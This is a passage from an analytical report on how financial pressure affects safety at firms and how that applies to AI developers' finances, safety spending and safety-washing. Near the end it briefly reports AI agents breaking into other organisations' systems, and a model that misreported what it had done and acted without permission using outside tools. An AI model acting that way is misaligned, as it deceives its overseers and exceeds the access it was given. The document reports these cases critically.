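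Each test also has problems. The oil test includes only 19 affected firms. In the crisis test, 59% of the affected workplaces were in consumer industries, compared with 21% in the comparison group, and injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched the groups on one characteristic at a time, including past injury trends, the effect remained statistically significant in 11 of 12 versions. The tax-holiday result is significant only at the 10% level in the main calculation. But a firm's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

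The tax holiday also reduced injuries more at firms with more debt, as we would expect if a shortage of money had limited their safety spending.

Cutting safety seems to be costly in the long run. Firms with higher injury rates had lower market values the following year, while future injuries had no clear link with current value. Cohn and Wardlaw report that a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate reduced firm value by 6.1%, but their calculation gives a fall of 0.061 in *Q*, the ratio of market value to book assets. *Q* averaged about 1.7 in their sample, so the fall in market value is closer to 4%.

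They also estimate that each injury costs a firm about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, though the inputs they list give about $123,000. Poor management could both cause injuries and lower a firm's value, so neither figure is certain. But if injuries do cost firms this much, a constrained firm that cuts safety saves money now and bears some of the cost later, rather than shifting all of it to its workers. A firm that makes a false green claim to get a loan might be making a similar trade.

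### Airlines and product recalls

Financial trouble may also endanger customers. Cohn and Wardlaw summarise a 1997 study by Georges Dionne and others, *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, which found that serious accidents were more likely at airlines with lower operating margins. It also found some evidence that debt mattered, but only at airlines with negative equity (liabilities greater than assets). This fits the argument that firms near bankruptcy take more risks, but these airlines were probably short of cash too, so the pattern could also reflect an inability to pay for maintenance.

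*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The study also used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, so its results don't rest only on comparing indebted firms with others.

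Recalls are an awkward measure of safety because a firm that finds a fault and recalls the product is acting more responsibly than one that says nothing. If firms in financial trouble delay recalls to save money, recall figures understate the effect of debt on product safety.

### When a boom makes safety expensive

Injuries tend to rise in economic booms, even though firms then have more money to spend on safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain this with a model in which a higher price for a firm's product affects safety in two ways. It brings in money that can pay for safety equipment, but it also makes every hour of production more valuable, so the firm gives up more revenue for each hour it spends on training or inspection.

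For example, suppose a gold mine stops digging for an hour to inspect its tunnels and loses ten ounces of output. The inspection prevents $12,000 of expected accident costs. When gold sells for $1,000 an ounce, the lost output is worth $10,000 and the inspection is worthwhile. At $1,500 an ounce, the lost output is worth $15,000, so the mine keeps digging. The higher price helps the mine afford stronger roof supports, but it also makes stopping work to check them more expensive.

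In the model, the effect of price on accidents is:

$$\frac{dA}{dp} = A_q\frac{dq}{dp} + A_T\frac{dT}{dq}\frac{dq}{dp} + A_E\frac{dE}{dp}$$

Here *A* is accidents, *p* is the price of the product, *q* is output, *T* is training and *E* is safety equipment. A subscript shows how accidents respond to a small increase in that item. The first term is positive because the firm produces more, which is dangerous in itself. The second is also positive, because extra production leaves less time for training. The third is negative because the firm buys more equipment. The theory alone doesn't determine whether accidents rise or fall overall.

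If the firm gets extra cash but the price of its product stays the same, only the equipment term changes, so accidents should fall. This assumes that better equipment doesn't lead the firm to work faster or train less. If it does, extra cash alone could increase accidents.

### What happened in American mines

Charles and colleagues tested the model on American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. Metals such as gold, copper and uranium trade on world markets, and a single mine is too small to affect their prices. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for instance, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad, which lowered the price for reasons unrelated to safety at American mines. Mines must also report their injuries, staff and working hours to a federal regulator every quarter.

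Higher prices made mines more dangerous. These are the estimated effects of a 10% rise in the price of a mine's metal, measured in the following quarter except for the violations, which are averages over neighbouring quarters:

| Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | 3.3% |
| Injuries per full-time worker | 1.5% |
| Safety violations found in routine inspections | 1.3% |
| Violations involving a high degree of negligence | 0.5% |

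The injury rate rose, so injuries increased by more than the extra hours would explain. Future prices had no effect, as we would expect if the price caused the rise. Violations are useful evidence because inspectors visit on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Negligent violations suggest that managers' decisions played a part, as well as tired or careless workers.

New staff account for part of the increase. A 10% price rise led to about 1.5% more injuries among workers with less than six months at the mine, but only about 0.5% more among longer-serving workers. Reporting may explain some of the rest, since workers may be less afraid to report an injury when jobs are plentiful. It can't explain everything, because injuries that killed or disabled workers or kept them off work are harder to hide, and they rose too. But they rose by only about 0.5%, compared with 1.4%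 for all injuries.

To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose parent company also mined a different metal. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine can spend some of the profit at the gold mine, where an hour of work is worth no more than before. Injuries at a mine fell by about 0.2% when the average price of its sister mines' metals rose by 10%, but increased by about 1.2% when the price of its own metal rose by the same amount.

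The fall is small, but money may matter more than it suggests, because nobody knows how much of the extra profit reached each mine. The result held when Charles and colleagues counted only sister mines in other counties, which makes it less likely that the company was just moving workers between mines. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce made no difference.

The effect appeared within a quarter, which seems fast for new machinery. Charles and colleagues note that mines can replace some equipment quickly. They also suggest that a firm with extra cash may not need to speed up production to pay its creditors.

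A 10% rise in the price of the metal a mine produces increased injuries by about 0.7% at independent mines, compared with 1.6% at mines belonging to larger groups. Independent mines probably have more trouble raising money, so the extra income may have improved safety more there, offsetting part of the harm from the boom. However, the difference between the two kinds of mine is significant only at the 10% level.

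### Shortage and boom

Safety therefore suffers both when a firm can't pay for it and when production becomes too valuable for the firm to interrupt. These results don't conflict with those of Cohn and Wardlaw, because their oil test covered only workplaces that didn't produce oil. Those workplaces got the money from the boom without the pressure to produce more.

| Event | Money for safety | Cost of stopping work | Injuries |
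|---|---|---|---|
| A sister business makes a windfall profit | More | Unchanged | Fell |
| Lenders stop refinancing the firm's debt | Less | Little direct change | Rose |
| The price of the firm's own product rises | More | Higher | Rose |
| Demand grows faster than the firm can raise money | Less than it needs | Higher | Not tested, but the theory predicts a rise |

The last case combines both dangers. If the battery maker's orders kept growing but investors stopped buying its shares, it would have a strong reason to run its production lines without a break and little money to make them safer.

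Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might vary the severity of enforcement with demand for a firm's product. In the gold mine example, a fine that added $4,000 to the expected cost of skipping the inspection would make the inspection worthwhile again at $1,500 an ounce. A loan would not, because the mine's owner already has the money for the inspection and is choosing to keep digging.

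### Pressure to meet a forecast

Managers can also feel short of money when the firm isn't, because investors expect a certain profit. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared American firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The injury rate was therefore about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat forecasts, and between 5% and 15% higher after the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

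Both dangers in the mining study seem to be present here. Injuries at firms that barely met their forecasts were linked to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training, and to heavier workloads. A manager who needs another cent of profit per share may cancel a safety course and ask people to work faster. Low profits alone don't explain the pattern, since the comparison group includes firms that missed their forecasts.

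*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the link was weaker where unions were strong, where state rules made injuries more expensive for employers, and where firms did a lot of government work. Governments often refuse contracts to firms with poor safety records. In each case the firm had more to lose from an injury. Heavier penalties seem to restrain pollution in a similar way when money is tight.

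Earnings pressure may also explain a puzzling link between corporate taxes and workplace injuries. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) covers 13 increases and 20 cuts in American states' corporate tax rates. Injury rates rose by 6% after the increases, or by 9.4% when compared with workplaces just across the state border. The tax cuts had no effect on injury rates.

The average tax increase was only 0.8 percentage points. For a firm whose taxable profit is 10% of its assets, that costs 0.08% of assets a year. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates imply that a loss this small would raise injuries by less than 0.1%. Either the 6% figure is too high or firms were reacting to something other than the lost cash. The effect was strongest at firms that barely met their profit forecasts, so managers may have been trying to protect reported profit. Firms also tend to borrow more after a tax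 increase, which could add to the pressure.

### Lenders and new owners

Loan agreements often contain covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum net worth. If a firm breaches one, its lenders can demand early repayment, and they can use that threat to insist that the firm cut its costs. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied 2,049 American firms between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a breach, the number of safety violations rose by 22%.

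Their method relies on covenants having a sharp threshold. If a loan requires a current ratio of 1.5, a firm with a ratio of 1.49 is in breach and a firm with 1.51 isn't, though their finances are almost the same. If violations jump at that point, the lenders' new power is a more likely cause than the firm's weak finances. But Chatterjee and colleagues included firms up to 20% from the threshold, so they also compared firms with ratios of 1.2 and 1.8, whose finances differ a good deal. After they controlled for distance from the threshold, the increase among these firms was similar, at 25%.

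The violations come from enforcement records, and their number can rise without anyone being hurt. For example, a breach may lead to layoffs, and angry workers may complain to inspectors. But Chatterjee and colleagues also used a separate government survey and found higher injury rates after breaches, which supports their conclusion that safety itself got worse.

The reported rise in penalties was 83%, though the coefficient behind this figure would normally mean a rise of about 15%. Either way, the average firm in the sample paid only $5,591 in safety penalties over a year, which would hardly discourage a firm from cutting costs to satisfy its bank.

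Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the effect was larger at firms without a credit rating and smaller where unions were strong. The increase was statistically significant only at unrated firms, but the estimates for rated and unrated firms are too close to show a real difference. The same is true of the comparison between firms with more and less union membership.

A bank may press a firm for more safety or less, depending on whether an accident would cost the bank money. After an American court made it harder for companies to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, creditors seem to have pushed them to prevent pollution, because those costs threatened repayment. Workplace injuries threaten repayment much less, at least in the short run, so creditors have less reason to press for their prevention.

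*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of publicly traded American companies, even though private-equity buyers usually load the company with debt. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. The firms also had fewer safety violations. Job cuts were concentrated in workplaces with relatively little risk of injury, so the firms didn't become safer simply by cutting their most dangerous jobs.

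An earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw's *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), found no such fall in injuries when the company had already been private. It attributes the improvement at formerly public companies to relief from stock-market pressure for short-term results, which fits the evidence on profit forecasts. Private-equity firms may also choose companies whose problems they know how to fix. They have a reason to improve safety, because companies where injuries fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, where the owners could sell their shares. So more debt doesn't always mean less safety, especially if the owners can wait for the benefits.

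### Safety records and safety claims

These studies measure injuries, accidents, recalls and violations, but they seldom look at what firms said about safety. A mine that cancelled its inspections during a boom might have advertised its commitment to its workers or said nothing. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a lack of money can reduce safety, but not that firms compensate by promoting their safety more.

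*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* is an exception, though it is about scrutiny rather than money. Firms followed by more stock analysts had fewer injuries, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety when presenting results to investors. Talk and safety increased together, the opposite of what we would expect if firms were substituting one for the other. Managers may have discussed safety more because they had better safety results to report, or because analysts asked more questions.

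## Are AI developers financially constrained?

AI developers' finances differ as much as the battery maker's and the cement maker's. Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations and raised more in its November 2026 share sale than any company had before. OpenAI's operating loss is larger than its revenue, and in early December it was struggling to complete a much smaller fundraising. Google and Meta pay for AI with profits from their other businesses.

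### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus for selling shares, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

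ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Most of the loss therefore arose because investors valued the company more highly, which makes money easier to raise.

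Anthropic also had plenty of money before it sold any shares to the public. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the first half of the year its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

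The share sale went ahead on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, and later reports put them above $100 billion. At the sale's valuation of $1.5 trillion, the existing owners gave up only about 5% of the company to raise $81.3 billion.

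The shares closed their first day at $97, which gave Anthropic a value of $1.3 trillion according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). The price had risen but the reported value had fallen, so the two valuations must count the shares differently. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some investors had hoped for $2 trillion and that Anthropic set its price range during a sell-off of AI stocks. Anthropic was able to raise a record sum in a bad month for its industry, so it is not financially constrained in any useful sense.

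### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) puts its loss at $21 billion, while *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts it at $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. The smaller figure equals spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion, so it is probably the operating loss, and the larger one probably includes other charges.

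OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion including pay in shares, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic reports higher revenue than OpenAI partly because it counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

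OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples as it hopes (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

OpenAI's latest fundraising has gone badly. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but it later lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. At the 2026 rate, $11 billion would cover about three months of spending, though OpenAI may also have money left from earlier rounds.

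By the definition used earlier, OpenAI is constrained if the cost of each extra dollar rises steeply as it raises more. To raise $20 billion by selling shares, its owners would give up 1.4% of the company at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 1.6% at $1.25 trillion, and only 2.5% even at $800 billion. If investors would buy at $800 billion, OpenAI can raise the money but is holding out for a better price.

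OpenAI's finances look worse over several years. In a July presentation, it told investors that it expected to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. To raise all of that from shares, it would have to sell about 22% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 35% at $800 billion. OpenAI is making heavy losses and seems to be becoming financially constrained, but there is no sign of distress, which would mean trouble paying what it already owes.

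### Developers with other sources of money

xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. SpaceX can clearly raise money. But investors were also buying its rockets and satellites, so the sale doesn't show how much xAI could have raised alone.

Google and Meta depend far less on investors' enthusiasm for AI. In 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $132 billion and Meta made about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. Their businesses generated enough cash to cover their capital spending, which was about $91 billion at Alphabet and $72 billion at Meta, much of it on data centres. Both have also sold bonds, but a company that borrows because the terms are good is not short of money.

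Zhipu, a Beijing developer, is much smaller. It lost about 3 billion yuan (roughly $410 million) in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. It raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised. Zhipu is also short of advanced chips, which money can't easily fix because the American government restricts its access to them.

| Developer | Making a loss? | Constrained? | In distress? |
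|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A small operating loss in the latest quarter | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, a very large one | Increasingly | No sign of it |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Not separable from the rest of SpaceX here | SpaceX is not | No sign of it |
| Google and Meta | No | No | No |
| Zhipu | Yes, in 2024 | Probably, compared with its American rivals | No sign of it |

### How a firm can lose billions and still raise money

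Investors pay for the profits they expect, so a firm can lose money for years without running short of cash. Suppose a developer will lose $40 billion a year for two years and then earn $100 billion a year forever. An investor who wants a 10% return would value it at about $757 billion, only $69 billion less than if it broke even in the first two years.

The same calculation shows how quickly funding could disappear. If the investor comes to expect profits of $50 billion a year instead of $100 billion, the developer's value falls by more than half, to about $344 billion, while its losses and bills stay the same. A steelmaker's lenders can assess its existing plant, but much of an AI developer's value depends on profits it has not yet made, so it could go from unconstrained to constrained in a few weeks.

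### What the usual measures would show

The KZ index measures constraint poorly in such firms because a high market value raises the score, and a higher score indicates tighter constraint. A hypothetical developer has $200 billion of assets, including $140 billion in cash, and a cash flow of $8 billion. It has no debt and pays no dividends. If investors value it at $1.4 trillion, it scores 1.02, below the cement maker's 2.38.

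If its market value doubles, its score rises to 3.00 and it looks more constrained than a firm that can't afford a kiln, even though it could raise twice as much money by selling the same stake. If its market value falls by 80% instead, its score drops to −0.56, so it would look less constrained when investors had lost interest in it.

Convertible notes distort the score further if a researcher counts them as debt. Suppose a developer has $60 billion of notes and $100 billion of shareholders' equity, so its leverage is 0.375. If its share price jumps and the notes' value doubles to $120 billion, the resulting accounting loss cuts equity to $40 billion and raises leverage to 0.75. That adds almost 1.2 points to the score, though the firm hasn't borrowed any more money.

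Other measures of financial constraint would also mislead. Anthropic plans no dividends (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so a study that treated firms that pay no dividends as constrained would include it. Software that searches company filings specifically for trouble raising money might do better, but it could misread prospectuses, which lawyers fill with warnings. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

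Measures based on debt can also understate financial constraints, because they can miss long contracts to buy computing. A firm that couldn't keep a promise to rent a data centre in 2029 would be in serious trouble, even though that promise is not a loan.

### Promises to pay for computing

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. AdValorem's investment newsletter *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that nearly half the total is due before the end of 2030, and that about $213.8 billion is conditional or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining commitments, roughly $680 billion, are unconditional and carry no such right.

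Anthropic's $69.8 billion bill for the coming year looks manageable. Its cash, credit and share sale together come to well over three times that amount, and much of the bill is for ordinary running costs that revenue should cover. Paying the later bills depends on revenue growth. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030, or about $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic would still owe most of the money if it stopped gaining customers.

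OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. If that is right, OpenAI has promised to pay considerably more than Anthropic over the same years, with less revenue.

Under these contracts, a fall in demand could quickly push either firm into distress, without a long period of thin profits first. The contracts don't make either firm distressed today, but a developer worried about this risk has a reason to protect its revenue now, even while it has cash in the bank.

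### Shortage or boom?

Anthropic was short of computing capacity despite having cash. In one quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing also rose, from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

AI developers face the same pressure as the gold mine, where a higher gold price made it more expensive to stop digging and inspect the tunnels. A developer that takes chips away from paying customers for a week of safety tests gives up roughly three times as much revenue per dollar of computing as it did six months earlier. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages, and the chips might come out of the research budget instead. Raising more money wouldn't remove this pressure, because it would help only if it bought more chips,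 and those chips could also be serving customers.

Competition also pushes developers to release models quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to disappointing models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Customers seem to switch quickly, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A developer that holds back a good model for two months may therefore lose business that it can't easily win back. Google and Meta face this pressure too, despite their profits.

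A stock-market listing adds pressure to meet profit forecasts and keep the share price up. American firms that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries, and analysts now forecast Anthropic's profits too. Anthropic's founders keep control through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders can't simply replace them. But a falling share price would still make the next fundraising more expensive and staff less willing to accept pay in shares. OpenAI has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027, so good news about revenue is especially valuable to it in the months before then.

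| Pressure | Who feels it most | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Having to raise money again and again | OpenAI, Zhipu | Shortage |
| Fixed payments for computing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Shortage, but only if revenue disappoints |
| Investors' expectations after or before a listing | Anthropic, OpenAI | Pressure to meet a forecast, with or without a shortage |
| Scarce and lucrative computing | Any developer with more customers than chips | Boom |
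| Rivalry over release dates | All of them | Boom |

OpenAI comes closest to a situation where demand grows faster than the firm can raise money. Its revenue rose by almost 50% in a single quarter while its investors hesitated. The theory predicts that safety should suffer under this combination, though nobody has tested it in mines or factories. Anthropic in late 2026 seems to have booming demand and very little shortage of money.

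### What developers spend on safety

We can't test that prediction with spending figures because none of these developers is known to publish how much money, how many staff or what share of its computing goes to safety. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but that total doesn't show how many work on safety. The $2.0 billion charge for matching donations is charitable giving, so it doesn't measure safety spending either.

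In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research, over four years, on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It didn't say how much computing power that was, and outsiders couldn't work it out.

Even a published safety budget would be hard to interpret. Training a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent is both safety work and part of making a product that companies will buy, so one developer might count the whole cost as safety spending and another none of it. Cohn and Wardlaw could use injury records instead of spending, but no equivalent record covers all AI developers in the same way.

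The costs of restraint may also be much larger than any safety department's budget. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all of that growth depended on new models and every release had come a month later, Anthropic would have earned about $1.8 billion less in the third quarter, more than a tenth of its revenue. This assumption is extreme, since some customers would have bought more of the older models. But a loss of this kind would not appear in the accounts as spending on safety.

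Anthropic's filing gives one clue to what enforcing its own rules might cost. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion. Not every violation is dangerous, and the estimate doesn't show how much business Anthropic gave up by banning these customers. But it suggests that catching them sooner would have cost far more in lost sales than in staff.

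## Does the need for money shape what AI developers say about safety?

Since AI developers don't publish their safety budgets, the best evidence is what they did when a safety measure would have hurt their business. A shortage of money doesn't explain these decisions well. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development and refused military contract terms. Its executives later said the refusal could cost the company billions of dollars. OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that September while trying to raise money from investors. Google has published safety information late despite its enormous profits. Competition and the need to satisfy governments seem to matter at least as much as money.

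### What safety-washing means

Safety-washing is when a developer makes safety claims without backing them up with costly safety work or restraint. Some people in AI ethics were using the word by 2018. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) compared the practice with greenwashing and listed several tactics. For example, a developer can focus on whichever approach to safety suits it, or use "safety" to mean something else the public wants from AI, such as good manners.

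A developer can also present ordinary progress as safety progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of AI models on safety tests and on tests of general ability. Scores on many of the safety tests rose with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. For example, a larger model might score 85% on a safety test of trick medical questions where the old one scored 70%, because it knows more medicine. Its developer could then announce that it is safer without having done any safety work, even though the larger model may also be better at explaining how to make a poison. They recommend using safety tests on which scores don't rise automatically as models become more capable.

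Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A researcher can compare a utility's claims with the tonnes of carbon it emitted, but AI safety has no agreed unit, and experts disagree about which kinds of safety work are useful. It is easier to judge whether a safety measure delayed a product, reduced revenue, committed the developer to something it couldn't easily undo, or let outsiders check its work. A developer that only wants to look safe has little reason to accept any of these effects, so a measure that has one is more credible than a blog post.

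The test can still give the wrong result. A company may delay a product because it doesn't work, or give up one customer and gain ten others from the publicity. Some cheap measures are also useful, so a measure that fails the test isn't necessarily safety-washing.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment. According to about six people who knew the team's work, it never received anything close to that share. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after less than a year. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew cites later reporting by the *New Yorker* that the team received 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

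The promise was so vague that it was hard to break. It covered four years, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI was on schedule until it disbanded the team.

Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work, and put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

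We don't know whether OpenAI refused the chips because it was short of money. Chips were scarce, and the company could use them to train and run products. In that respect, OpenAI resembles the gold mine that won't stop digging to inspect its tunnels at least as much as the cement maker that can't afford a kiln.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes a passage in which the company described this as a requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

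Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments weren't requiring similar safeguards of everyone.
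- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with published safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it reports on its own progress towards them. It also publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. The models it had in February didn't yet require such a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes rules on selecting the reviewers and what access to give them.

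An executive also gave a commercial reason, telling *TIME* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. OpenAI had allowed for the same problem a year earlier in its 2025 safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that a clause let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

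The timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause under certain conditions because it was short of money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. It was much richer by the time it withdrew it. The accusation in the title may still be right, because a pause costs a company more as its revenue grows. The promise also resembled a distant net-zero pledge in that it cost nothing until its conditions arrived, and by Anthropic's own account its models were approaching the thresholds.

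Openly withdrawing a promise brings a company's claims closer to its conduct, so it is not in itself safety-washing. Anthropic argues that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. That would have been a clearer example of safety-washing. But the company had received credit for the promise for more than two years, and dropped it before it became expensive to keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises.

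### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI's next major safety decisions were much more costly than its 2023 promise. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

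OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and began monitoring its models more closely. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models did. If OpenAI monitored half of all the computing it used to run models, the extra computing would equal 10% of the total. OpenAI therefore used a considerable amount of computing for safety without having promised a percentage in advance, though the 20% for monitoring isn't comparable with the 20% it promised in 2023.

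On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks alone. However, Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) gives the same two reasons in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

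OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. If all of OpenAI's recent growth depended on new models, that delay would cost roughly $1 billion in revenue. The real cost was probably lower, because a model that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is a faulty product as well as a safety problem, and releasing it could also have lost customers.

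Even so, a shortage of money does not easily explain the decision. OpenAI needed capital more than its main rivals did, and good news about a new model might have helped it raise some, but it went without that news, at least for a while. On the same day, it took a much cheaper step by publishing guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

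### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to any lawful use and threatened to exclude the company from its systems and label it a supply-chain risk, which would discourage other contractors from using Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) makes one safety argument in the usual sense, that AI is not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and also argues that mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy.

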